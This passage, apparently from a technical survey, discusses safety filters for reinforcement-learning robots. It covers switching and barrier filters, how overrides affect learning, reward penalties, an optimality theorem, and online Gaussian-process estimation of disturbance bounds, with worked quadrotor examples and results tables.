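The filter picks the command closest to the proposal among those that meet the constraint. The constant $c$ sets how fast $h$ may fall. The larger $h$ is, the faster it may fall, and at $h = 0$ it may not fall at all. When the command enters the dynamics linearly, as thrust does here, finding the closest allowed command is a quadratic program, which a small on-board computer can solve in real time.

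The table compares the braking that each filter enforces under the worst disturbance when a quadrotor is falling at 3 m/s and the learning policy keeps the motors off. The barrier function is $V$, with $c$ = 2 per second.

| Altitude (m) | $V$ (m) | Switching filter (m/s²) | Barrier filter (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.21 | none | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | none | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | none | 3.0 |
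| 1.29 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The switching filter lets the learner act freely for longer, then takes over completely. The barrier filter intervenes over a much larger region but leaves the learner partly in control. Fisac and colleagues' argument applies to the third row. If the real push is 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 1.5, the barrier filter's partial correction brakes at only 1.5 m/s², whereas full thrust would brake at 2 m/s².

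Designers usually write barrier functions by hand, and these can be too cautious at low speed and unsafe at high speed. Tonkens and Herbert repair such functions with reachability. They start the grid calculation from the hand-written function instead of the margin function, and prove that no sweep makes the result less safe. They demonstrated the method only in simulation. They also show that a filter can use the ordinary $V$ in the constraint above, except where $V$ has kinks.

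The main reason to correct gently is to avoid chattering, a rapid alternation between the two controllers. When full thrust has lifted $V$ just above zero, the switching rule returns control to a learning policy that may immediately cut the motors again. Fisac and colleagues saw some chattering near the boundary in their first flight. Oh and colleagues found that it ruined the switching filter's performance on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An adversary pushed the robot's torso with up to 50 newtons, and a trial failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. The robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials with no filter, 38% with the switching filter and 100% with a barrier filter. The switching filter also kept the robot from making much progress.

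That result doesn't show that switching itself is unsafe, because both filters used a neural network to approximate $V$, and a filter that waits until the last moment to intervene has no room for errors in $V$. With an accurate table of $V$ and a suitable margin, a switching filter keeps its guarantee, and chattering mainly reduces smoothness and slows learning.

### What an override teaches the learner

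A typical reinforcement learning algorithm learns from records of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Overrides corrupt these records. Suppose the quadrotor's policy proposes zero thrust at the boundary, the filter substitutes full thrust, and the vehicle stops falling and climbs. If the record pairs the climb with the proposed action, it is evidence to the algorithm that cutting the motors makes the vehicle go up. The filter would also have replaced half thrust with full thrust, producing the same climb, so the algorithm can't learn from the record that half thrust was the better proposal.

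The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording the executed action when training a critic, which would otherwise assign outcomes to actions that the robot never took. This suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions chosen by any policy. They can use the filter's actions like an expert's demonstrations, learning, for example, that full thrust in a given state makes the vehicle climb.

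On-policy algorithms learn only from the actions of their current policy. They use the results of those actions to estimate how a small change to the policy would alter the reward. An action that the policy would never have chosen is of little use for this estimate. *CommonPower* (2024), which describes a software toolkit for controlling power grids, warns that recording the safe action can therefore be a problem for on-policy learners. The Berkeley quadrotor used an on-policy algorithm, and Fisac and colleagues report that the overrides slowed its learning until it climbed away from the boundary after about 40 seconds.

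Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, give the opposite advice for on-policy learners, which is to record the proposed action. This is consistent if the filter counts as part of the robot's environment, because proposing zero thrust at the boundary then does make the vehicle climb. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) likewise distinguishes designs that treat the safeguard as part of the environment from designs that treat it as part of the policy. In the first kind, the algorithm needs no modification, but what it learns is true only while the filter stays on.

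### Making the boundary visible in the reward

However the algorithm records overrides, its task reward may contain no hint of where the boundary is. A policy told only to track a low altitude will keep diving at the boundary, and the filter will keep stopping it. Akametalu and colleagues proposed adding the safety function to the cost, the quantity that their algorithm minimises:

$$C_S(x,u) = C(x,u) - w \log\big(V(x) - V_L\big).$$

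Here $C$ is the original cost, $w$ is a small weight, and $V_L$ is the level at which the filter takes over, normally zero. The logarithm barely changes deep inside the safe set, but the penalty grows without limit as the robot nears the boundary. The penalty affects learning through its slope, which is proportional to $w/(V - V_L)$. With the paper's weight of $w = 0.002$ and $V_L$ at zero, this factor is 0.005 where $V$ is 0.4 and 0.5 where $V$ is 0.004, so the penalty has almost no effect on learning until the robot is very close to the boundary.

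The penalty was tested on a simulated cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pendulum hanging from it. The cart had to swing the pendulum upright and balance it 0.25 m from the centre of the track, without running off the ends, which were 0.5 m either side of the centre. It could push with up to 25 newtons, and the safety analysis assumed a disturbance of up to 5 newtons. The policy was a weighted sum of ten features, five for when the pendulum was above the horizontal and five for when it was below. The algorithm ran for 100 seconds with the penalty and 100 seconds without. With the penalty, the cart learned the swing-up sooner and the safe policy took over less often.

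This was a single comparison in simulation, presented as two pairs of curves, so it shows that the penalty can help but not by how much in general. The penalty also sacrifices some modularity, because the designer has to change the cost and this particular algorithm needs the gradient of $V$ in its update rule. It discourages the robot from going near the boundary even when the task requires it, although a weight as small as 0.002 limits the effect.

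Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the proposed and the executed action, a method that works with any filter. The penalty is zero as long as the filter passes every command unchanged, and it arrives before any constraint is broken. They also filtered actions during training and started each trial from a state that the filter could certify as safe. Their predictive filter searches at each step for a safe trajectory over a short horizon, rather than using a table of $V$.

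In simulation, a small quadrotor learned to fly a figure eight whose outer edges lay slightly beyond the permitted positions, so following the path exactly would break the constraints. The best possible score was 250. The table gives average scores over five training runs, each tested from 100 starting points.

| Training method | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a constraint |
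|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |

In the first row, adding the filter to a policy trained without it lowers the score by 22 points. Training with the filter recovers most of that loss, but the gap between 200 and 214 is modest given that scores vary by about 14 to 17 points within each group. A policy can also come to depend heavily on its filter, as in the third row, where the score is 214 with the filter and 31 without it. A heavier correction penalty restored the average score, but every policy still broke constraints once the filter was off. The few violations during filtered training occurred because the team had softened the constraints so that the search always had a solution.

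Filtering also reduced the experience needed to learn. With filtering, safe starts and the correction penalty, the policy passed a score of 200 after 2.5 times fewer steps than with standard training. Each step took about five times as long to compute, because the predictive filter solves an optimisation problem at each step. A filter that looks up $V$ in a table would avoid most of that computation.

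The researchers then tested policies trained entirely in simulation on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor. A policy trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for violations averaged 264 out of a possible 375, while one trained with the filter averaged 316. A policy trained with only a heavy penalty averaged 312, so the filter's advantage over the penalty was about 1% on the real vehicle.

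### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

These experiments can't settle whether filtering limits what a learner can eventually achieve, since any gap might close with more training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with the right filter, the eventual loss in performance is zero. The same four researchers, including Jaime Fisac, later carried out the quadruped study.

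The method starts with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state. The method adds a set of failure states and requires the probability of ever entering one to be zero. The maximal safe set, $\Omega^*$, is the largest set of states from which some policy can meet this requirement. In each state $s$ of $\Omega^*$, the safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ are those that cannot lead out of $\Omega^*$.

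A perfect filter $\phi$ takes a state and a proposed action, and returns an action to execute. It has to satisfy two conditions:

1. Whatever the proposal, the executed action is safe.
2. If the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it alone.

The learner then trains in a filtered decision process. The states and proposed actions are the same as before, but the executed action determines the reward and the next state. This treats the filter as part of the environment, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise for on-policy learners. The theorem has three parts. First, the robot never leaves $\Omega^*$, whatever sequence of policies the learner uses. Second, any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one. Third, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered process is, when run through the same filter,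 within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails.

The first claim follows directly from the definition of the filter, and the second from the fact that the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process. The third rests on a comparison of two choices. Suppose that a state offers three actions, where $a$ and $b$ are safe and $c$ is not, and the filter replaces $c$ with $b$. A learner in the filtered process chooses among proposals whose effects are $a$, $b$ and $b$. A learner restricted to safe actions chooses between $a$ and $b$. The best option is the same for both. In general,

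$$\sup_{a}\Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[W(s')\big]\Big\} \;=\; \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[W(s')\big]\Big\},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $s'$ the next state and $W$ any estimate of future reward. On the left, the filtered action determines $s'$, and on the right the safe action does. The two sides agree because the filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions: condition 1 keeps out every unsafe action, and condition 2 keeps every safe one.

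Each side is one step of a calculation that finds the best achievable reward by repeated updating. Because of the discount factor, each update shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so the calculation can converge to only one answer. The steps on both sides are identical, so both calculations converge to the same answer, and the best filtered reward equals the best safe reward. A policy also receives the same reward in the real process as in the filtered one, because the same actions reach the motors.

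The filter therefore removes only actions that every safe policy must avoid. The theorem compares the learner with the best *safe* policy, so a policy that is free to break constraints can still score higher on tasks where doing so increases reward, such as the figure-eight task.

Oh and colleagues checked the theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmarks. In both, a small wheeled robot had to stay inside a square wall. In one it drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as possible along a painted line. The learner had 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task, with five runs each. They compared two filters:

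- The rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and passed the action only if the robot came almost to a stop without a collision. It allowed no violations in either task, in any run.
- The value filter looked only at a neural network's estimate of $V$. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter, one that ended the trial at each violation and one that treated violations as a cost to limit on average.

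With both filters, the final scores matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the rollout filter led to the highest score and the fastest learning.

The zero violations were counted only while the task policy was training. The fallback policy and the estimate of $V$ came from a separate 2 million steps of simulated training, at least 13 times the number of steps allotted to the task. This separate training is harmless in a simulator, but a robot with no accurate simulator would need another way to get its filter, such as the reachability calculation with its assumed disturbance bound.

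### How far the theorem reaches in practice

The perfect filter needs the maximal safe set, which a designer can compute only with exact knowledge of the forces on the robot. A cautious disturbance bound produces a smaller set. The proof still holds for that set, but it guarantees only the best policy within it. If the task rewards fast dives to low altitude, the learner loses some of that reward however long it trains. A fixed switching margin has a similar effect, because it overrides harmless commands and so violates condition 2. Oh and colleagues had to choose such a margin for their value filter, so they tried a range of thresholds on $V$ and kept the ones that gave the best combination of score and safety, 0.4 for the goal task and 0.1 for the circle task.

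The theorem also assumes a fixed filter. The Berkeley method recomputes its safe set during the flight, and each new set changes the environment in which the learner trains. The theorem can apply between updates, but it doesn't guarantee that learning converges while the updates continue.

The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes, which Oh and colleagues explicitly leave to future work. The convergence claim holds with the filter only if the algorithm still explores enough, and a policy pinned to the safety boundary may not. The experiments gave mixed results. On the circle task, high speed near the line tends to carry the robot into the wall, so the filter prevented many wasted trials and sped up learning. On the goal task, the robot could often drive straight to its target without the filter intervening, and the gain was smaller. The Berkeley quadrotor started from the worst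 possible policy with an on-policy algorithm, and the filter slowed its learning at first.

Unfiltered learning often compares less favorably on a physical robot than in these benchmarks, because a crash can end the training. Even a filter that slows learning at each step can produce a working policy sooner if the robot would otherwise crash repeatedly.

### Bringing the robot back between trials

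Most learning algorithms divide experience into trials, each beginning from a suitable state. A simulator can restart automatically, but on hardware someone usually has to carry the robot back, recharge it or free it from a corner. A filter that only prevents crashes doesn't remove this work, because it may leave the robot safe but far from where the next trial should begin.

Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Back to Base*, extend the filter so that it also returns the robot to a chosen target region by a deadline. They replace the question "can the robot avoid failure?" with "can it avoid failure and still be in the target region when time runs out?" This is known as a reach-avoid problem. In the reachability calculation, only the final condition changes. At the deadline $T$, the value is no longer the margin $l(x)$ alone but

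$$V(x,T) = \min\{\, l(x),\; q(x) \,\},$$

where $q(x)$ is zero or more inside the target region and negative outside. The calculation then works backwards in time as before. Unlike the ordinary safety function, this one keeps its dependence on time, because a state that is acceptable with ten seconds left may be too far from home with one second left.

Early in a trial, the robot can move almost as freely as under an ordinary filter. As the deadline approaches, the set of permitted states shrinks towards the target and the filter steers the robot back. Begzadić and colleagues use the minimal-correction form, which solves a quadratic program at each step, so the learner keeps some influence during the return. Their proof for arrivals at any time up to the deadline assumes that the robot can stay in the target region after arriving, which is reasonable for a docking station.

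They tested the method on a cart-pole with four state variables, in simulation only. The cart was unsafe more than 1.5 m from the centre, and a forbidden range of pendulum angles blocked one of the two ways to swing up. At the end of each 15-second trial, the cart had to be nearly at rest in a zone 0.3 m wide, with the pendulum hanging almost still. This is a demanding finish, because the learner's own task pumps energy into the pendulum and the filter has to take it out again. The team ran an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic, with different filters and averaged the results over five runs:

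| Filter during training | Trials that became unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 99.437% |
| Safety only | 0.563% |
| Safety and return to target | 0.070% |
| Safety and return, each trial starting where the last one ended | 0.000% |

In the last case, nobody reset the simulation between trials, as when a robot learns unattended. All the versions earned similar rewards over the first ten seconds of each trial, before the return home dominated. With the safety-only filter, the cart ended its trials at scattered positions along the track. The researchers acknowledge that a policy trained this way still needs the filter after training.

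## How does evidence from the robot's own motion enlarge the safe set?

How freely the filter lets the robot move depends on the disturbance bound $D(x)$, which so far has been a guess of ±1.5 m/s² made before the first flight. In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) replaced such a guess with measurements. While their quadrotor learned to control its altitude, a parallel process learned how large the disturbance could be in different states and periodically recomputed the safe set. To their knowledge, no robot had done this before. The learned controller outperformed the one they had tuned by hand.

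Akametalu and colleagues kept this loop but criticised the way it updated the bound. They saw no principled treatment of outliers, of measurement noise, or of states between and beyond the measured ones. They replaced that step with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and an error bar for the disturbance at every state. Fisac and colleagues use the same loop:

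1. The robot records its state, its thrust command and its acceleration as it flies.
2. The computer subtracts the acceleration that the model predicts. The difference is called a residual.
3. A Gaussian process turns the residuals into an estimate and an error bar for $d(x)$ at every point of the grid.
4. An interval around each estimate becomes the new bound $D(x)$.
5. The computer solves the game again with this bound.
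6. The new $V$ and safe policy replace the old tables in the filter.

The robot keeps flying on the old tables during steps 3 to 5, which took about 2 seconds on the Berkeley quadrotor. Akametalu and colleagues ran the loop on batches of data because the Gaussian process's computation time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice the data takes eight times as long. Solving the game also takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) shortens step 5 by starting from the previous solution.

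### What a residual measures

For the quadrotor, the residual at the $i$-th measurement is

$$\hat d_i = \hat a_i - (k_T u_i + g + k_0),$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the measured acceleration and the bracket is the model's prediction. Suppose the vehicle is falling under full thrust, which in the running example should give it 5 m/s² upward. Its velocity changes from −2.00 to −1.82 m/s in one control period of a thirtieth of a second. That is 5.4 m/s², so the residual is +0.4 m/s², an unexplained upward push.

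The residual could come from ground effect, a fresh battery or a badly measured $k_T$, and the residual alone doesn't show which. The safety analysis doesn't require identifying the cause, but it must allow for measurement error, because dividing by a short time magnifies small errors. An error of 0.01 m/s in one of those two velocities changes the residual by 0.3 m/s².

### One residual, if the disturbance is constant

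The simplest case is a disturbance with the same unknown value everywhere. Before the flight, the designer believes that it lies within ±1.5 m/s² with 95% probability. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so this belief has mean 0 and standard deviation $s = 1.5/1.96 = 0.77$. The measurement noise has standard deviation $\sigma_n = 0.3$. After one residual $\hat d$, Bayes' rule gives another normal distribution, with

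$$\text{mean} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_n^2}\,\hat d, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{s^2\,\sigma_n^2}{s^2+\sigma_n^2}.$$

The fraction in front of $\hat d$ is 0.87 here, so the estimate moves 87% of the way from the old mean to the measurement, because the measurement is much more precise than the initial guess. With a residual of 0.4, the new mean is 0.35 and the new standard deviation is 0.28, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.89 m/s².

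The strongest downward push in the bound has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.20 m/s², so full thrust now brakes a fall at 4.8 m/s² in the worst case instead of 3.5. A vehicle at 1.5 m and falling at 3.5 m/s used to need 1.75 m to stop and now needs 1.28 m. Its $V$ rises from −0.25 to +0.22 m, so the state becomes safe. The highest safe falling speed at that altitude rises from 3.2 to 3.8 m/s. The safe set grows only because the new evidence rules out strong downward pushes that were possible on the earlier evidence, since the vehicle and the true disturbance are unchanged.

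The assumption that the disturbance is constant becomes dangerous as data accumulate. At 30 measurements a second, ten seconds of flight produce 300 residuals, and applying the same formulas repeatedly narrows the interval to ±0.03 m/s² around the estimate. If all those residuals came from the middle of the room, the analysis would use the same narrow interval at the floor, where the air may behave differently.

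### When the disturbance varies with the state

A Gaussian process avoids this by assuming only that nearby states have similar disturbances. A function called the kernel specifies how similar. Fisac and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel, which for altitude and velocity is

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x_1-x_1')^2}{2\ell_1^2} - \frac{(x_2-x_2')^2}{2\ell_2^2}\right).$$

This is the covariance between the disturbances at two states $x$ and $x'$, which determines how much we can learn about one by measuring the other. When $x = x'$, it equals $\sigma_f^2$, the variance of the disturbance before any data is collected. It shrinks as the states move apart, over a distance set by the length scales $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. Both Berkeley papers print the formula without the minus sign, which must be a slip because the covariance would then grow with distance.

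Given $N$ residuals, the estimate and its variance at any state $x$ are

$$\bar d(x) = k_x^{\top}\,(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,\hat{\mathbf d}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \sigma_f^2 - k_x^{\top}\,(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,k_x.$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf d}$ is the list of residuals, $k_x$ lists the covariances between $x$ and each measured state, $K$ is the $N \times N$ table of covariances among the measured states, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formulas assume, as the Berkeley group did, a zero mean before any data. The estimate is a weighted sum of the residuals, with more weight on those from states that resemble $x$. The variance starts at $\sigma_f^2$ and drops further when the measurements give more information about $x$. With a single residual at $x$ itself, both formulas reduce to those for the constant.

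Now suppose that the one residual of 0.4 was measured at 1.5 m, and that the disturbance varies only with altitude, with a length scale of 0.5 m:

| Altitude (m) | 95% interval for the disturbance (m/s²) | Worst-case braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.20 to 0.89 | 4.80 |
| 1.25 | −0.55 to 1.16 | 4.45 |
| 1.0 | −1.03 to 1.45 | 3.97 |
| 0.5 | −1.44 to 1.53 | 3.56 |
| 0 | −1.50 to 1.50 | 3.50 |

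The measurement gives almost no information about the last half-metre, where the vehicle would finish braking. If we add up the worst-case braking on the way down, a fall at 3.5 m/s from 1.5 m is unsafe again, because the vehicle would hit the ground at about 0.8 m/s. The highest safe speed is 3.4 m/s, only slightly above the original 3.2 m/s.

More measurements at 1.5 m would barely enlarge the safe set, but a second residual of 0.4, measured at 0.5 m, would raise the highest safe speed to 3.7 m/s. The robot can collect this measurement safely because a slow descent to 0.5 m was safe under the original bound. The safe set therefore grows mainly through data from the states in which the robot would have to brake, and the learning policy's task determines whether the robot visits those states.

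For every new batch, the computer chooses the values of $\sigma_f$, $\sigma_n$ and the length scales that make the observed residuals most probable, so the designer doesn't have to guess them. Between batches these values stay fixed and the width of the error bar depends only on where the robot has measured, so a surprising residual moves the estimate but doesn't widen the error bar. Fisac and colleagues also suggest treating time as an extra state variable when conditions drift, so that old measurements gradually lose their influence.

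Of the problems that Akametalu and colleagues identified, the model handles noise through $\sigma_n$ and the states between and beyond the data through the kernel. Outliers are harder to handle. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, an error of several m/s² is practically impossible, so the formulas treat a faulty reading as real. In the constant example, a single false residual of +4 would move the estimate to 3.5 and make the vehicle appear to brake at almost 8 m/s². Accurate readings nearby would reduce the error, but there may be none where data are sparse.

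### Choosing the probability p

The new bound is an interval around the estimate:

$$D(x) = \big[\,\bar d(x) - z\,\sigma(x),\;\; \bar d(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\,\big], \qquad z = \sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(p).$$

The designer chooses $p$, the probability that the disturbance at a given state lies inside the interval. The corresponding number of standard deviations is $z$. The error function, erf, gives the probability that a normal variable falls within a given distance of its mean, and its inverse converts a probability into a distance. Fisac and colleagues used $p = 0.95$, which gives $z = 1.96$.

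If the disturbance has $n$ components, such as pushes along different axes, $p^{1/n}$ replaces $p$ in the formula. With two components, each interval must hold with probability 0.975 for both to hold with probability 0.95, so $z$ rises to 2.24. This assumes the components are independent, and the intervals together form a box. An ellipse with the same probability would exclude the box's corners, where every component is extreme at once, but would require more computation.

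A higher $p$ makes the bound wider and the safe set smaller. The table shows the distance that a vehicle falling at 3 m/s needs to stop in the constant example:

| $p$ | $z$ | Before any data (m) | After one residual of 0.4 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 1.96 | 1.29 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 2.58 | 1.49 | 0.97 |
| 0.999 | 3.29 | 1.81 | 1.02 |

Before the robot has any data, raising $p$ from 95% to 99.9% removes half a metre from the safe set in a room 2.8 m high. After one good measurement it removes only 8 cm, because $z$ multiplies a much smaller standard deviation. A higher $p$ therefore shrinks the safe set mainly where the robot has not yet been. Fisac and colleagues warn that a $p$ very close to 1 may leave no safe set, while a low $p$ gives a large safe set whose bound later measurements are more likely to contradict. The probability applies to each state separately,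 which is a weaker guarantee than the same probability that the whole bound is correct.

### Why the safe set can also shrink

An update can shrink the safe set even when it reduces uncertainty, because it also moves the estimate, sometimes in a dangerous direction. If the first residual in the constant example had been −1.5 instead of +0.4, the new interval would be −1.85 to −0.75 m/s². This interval is just as narrow, but worst-case braking drops to 3.15 m/s², and a fall at 3.2 m/s from 1.5 m, which was barely safe, becomes unsafe. In this example, any residual below about −1.1 shrinks the safe set. If the vehicle is in a state removed from the set when the new tables arrive, its $V$ is negative, and the filter immediately applies the safe policy without a guarantee that it will be enough.

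A safe set can also shrink because the previous one was too large. Akametalu et al. and Fisac et al. both saw this in flight. The first set came from the cautious fixed bound. The second came from a small batch of data and was too permissive, and the third fell between them in size. Fisac et al. attribute the second set's error to too few data points.

The refitting step suggests how that can happen. Far from any data, the interval returns to $\pm z\sigma_f$, but the computer fits $\sigma_f$ to the same small batch. If a short flight in calm air produces residuals that mostly stay within ±0.3 m/s², the fitted $\sigma_f$ may be about 0.2 m/s². The bound in states the robot has never visited then narrows from ±1.5 to ±0.4 m/s². A designer could prevent this by imposing a minimum $\sigma_f$, but the safe set would then grow more slowly.

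According to Akametalu and colleagues, earlier methods assumed that each approximation of the safe set would be cautious and a little larger than the last, but real systems often violated that assumption. Their own loop allows a bad intermediate set, provided that a separate check on incoming measurements detects the mistake before the robot acts on it for long.

### Other ways to use the evidence

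*Learning Disturbances Online for Risk-Aware Control* (2023) also uses Gaussian process regression, but to bound the size of the gap between the predicted and actual motion. The method needed less than a minute of data for a drone flight. Size is a single number however many components the disturbance has, which keeps the regression small but discards direction. A bound on size alone would have to treat a steady upward push of 0.4 m/s² as a possible downward push that is equally strong.

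The Berkeley model adds the disturbance to the effect of the thrust, so the bound on the disturbance can't depend on the commanded thrust. This makes the bound looser than necessary at low thrust when a fault reduces the motors' output. Suppose a worn battery reduces the thrust of the running example's quadrotor by 10%. The loss is about 1.5 m/s² at full thrust, which produces 14.8 m/s² before gravity, and zero with the motors off. The bound has to allow for 1.5 m/s² in both cases.

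Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, model the uncertainty as $d_1(x) + d_2(x)\,u$, which depends on both the state $x$ and the command $u$. The worst-case $d_2$ depends on the sign of the command. The safe policy uses an extreme command only if it would still help under the worst-case $d_2$, and otherwise commands zero.

Five neural networks also replace the hand-written model. They learn the motion from the same data, and their average prediction serves as the model. The bound extends three standard deviations of their predictions to either side of that average. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so their spread replaces the Gaussian process's error bar.

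In simulation, the team trained the networks on 300 samples from a pendulum that had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. Because they knew the true equations, they could compute the true safe set for comparison:

- The set computed with their full method lay entirely inside the true one.
- Using the average prediction alone, with no allowance for error, produced a set that included unsafe states.
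- Ignoring the dependence on the command produced a smaller set than the full method.
- Conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets an error margin from held-out data, gave the same margin at every state. That margin had to cover the worst errors anywhere, and no state counted as safe.

The last result is a good argument for a bound that varies with the state, but a weaker one for neural networks, since a Gaussian process can also supply such a bound. Wang and colleagues call their measure of uncertainty heuristic and acknowledge that it may not reflect the real errors. Five networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues also trained the networks before the safety analysis, using recorded runs with random commands, so their tests don't show how to keep the robot safe while it collects its first data.

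It is also possible to skip the estimate of $d(x)$ altogether. Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, corrects $V$ directly with temporal differencing, a technique from reinforcement learning that compares the value of a state with the value of the state that follows it. Whenever the safe policy is in control, the computer moves $V(x)$ towards

$$\min\{\,l(x),\; V(x^+)\,\},$$

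where $x^+$ is the state that the robot actually reached one step later. This is the backward rule from the grid calculation, with the real world in place of the model and the opponent.

In the running example, suppose the vehicle is on the boundary at 1.29 m, falling at 3 m/s, with $V = 0$. Under full thrust and an actual upward disturbance of 0.4 m/s², it is at 1.01 m and falling at 2.46 m/s a tenth of a second later. The old table lists $V = 0.15$ m for that later state, so the computer can raise the first state's value to 0.15 m. If the disturbance were known exactly, the first state's value would be 0.45 m, and repeated visits would raise the estimate to that level.

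Each correction changes only a few grid entries, so the robot can make it during flight. But it improves $V$ only in states the robot has visited while following the safe policy, and each measurement contributes much less than it does in a full recomputation. The update also has no error bar, so with a high learning rate a single favorable gust could make a state look safer than it is. Akametalu tested this method in simulation. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* likewise starts from a cautious safe set and updates it as the robot learns, but takes its safe policy from training in simulation.

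### Should the game include future learning?

All these methods solve a game with no time limit using the robot's current bound on the disturbance, such as ±1.5 m/s². They therefore assume that the robot will never learn more about the disturbance, although one residual would be enough to narrow the interval.

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2023) argues that safety analysis for robots that interact with people makes the robots too cautious, and in extreme cases can cause catastrophic failures, because it treats the robot's current belief as fixed. Such failures can happen when that belief is too optimistic. For example, if a car believes that a driver will stay in lane and its safety analysis assumes this belief won't change, the car may enter a position that is safe only if the driver does stay in lane.

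Their team, which includes Jaime Fisac, makes the robot's belief part of the state. In their main example, a car approaches a person who is crossing the road and may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The two types can move at different speeds, and the car holds a probability $b(\theta)$ for each type $\theta$. Leaving aside noise and the car's own destination, the backward rule becomes

$$V(x,b) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\;\; \max_{u}\;\min_{o \,\in\, \hat U(x,b)} V(x^+, b^+) \Big\},$$

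where $o$ is the person's action, and $x^+$ and $b^+$ are the next physical state and the next belief. The set $\hat U(x,b)$ contains every action available to any type whose current probability is at least a threshold $\varepsilon$. If the car is almost sure that the person is on foot, the analysis leaves out sudden moves at Segway speed. The person can still begin to move in a way that raises the Segway's probability, and the analysis then restores those moves. Because the game includes this possibility, the car keeps enough room to respond.

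The opponent can now gain by deceiving the car, moving ambiguously so that both types stay plausible and then acting as whichever type is worse for the car. The car can also act to gain information. In one simulated run, the person alternated between the two styles of movement until the car turned left. To keep threatening the car, the person then had to move in a way that only a pedestrian would, and the car passed safely on the other side.

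The team simulated 1,000 random crossings for each policy, using a version with five state variables, which is small enough to solve on a grid. They then repeated the test with people who sometimes acted like a type that the car did not guard against because its estimated probability was too low.

| Car's policy | Failures | Average time (s) | Failures when people broke the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
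| Guard against the most probable type only | 11% | 4.49 | 16.4% |
| Guard against every type above the threshold, with no future learning | 3.1% | 5.20 | 3.7% |
| Guard against both types always | 0% | 6.27 | 0% |
| Include future learning in the game | 0% | 4.73 | 3.3% |

Accounting for future learning recovered most of the time lost to caution without reducing safety, as long as the assumption about the threshold held. When the assumption was wrong, only the policy that always guarded against both types had no failures.

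A version with 18 state variables was too large for a grid, so Hu and colleagues approximated the game with reinforcement learning and lost the formal guarantee. Against a person trained to cause collisions within the assumed limits, the policy with future learning failed in 5.7% of trials. A policy that always guarded against everything failed in 22.3% and usually ran out of time. When the adversary could ignore the limits, the policy with future learning failed in 36.4% of trials and the more guarded policy in 8.1%. They also applied the method to one intersection with a 200-dimensional state, in which 192 dimensions described the output of a neural network that predicts traffic.

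For the falling quadrotor, future learning would make little difference. Full thrust is the best way to stop a fall whatever the disturbance is, so learning more about the disturbance on the way down wouldn't change the command. The car benefits from future learning because it can choose, for example, whether to pass in front of the person or behind, and the better choice depends on what it learns.

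Extending the idea to the Berkeley method would also take a lot of computation. A belief about two types is one number, and a belief about a constant disturbance is two, a mean and a variance. A belief about an unknown function generally can't be summarized in a few numbers, and a grid solver can handle only a few extra state variables. An approximation that needs less computation is to solve the game with the current bound and solve it again when the evidence changes, but the robot then has an outdated bound between updates.

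## What does the filter do when new measurements contradict its model?

Between updates, the filter relies on a model that may be out of date. Each recomputation took about 2 seconds for the Berkeley quadrotor, and Fisac and colleagues note that on other systems it can take minutes or may have to run offline. A vehicle falling from 1.5 m hits the floor in about half a second, so it can't wait for new tables if it meets an unexpected downdraught. But it can compare each new measurement with the bound almost at once and apply the safe policy early if the two disagree.

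The safe policy also comes from the old model, so early intervention helps only if that policy still works when part of the model is wrong. A result about the level sets of $V$ gives a condition under which the policy still works.

### One correct level set is enough

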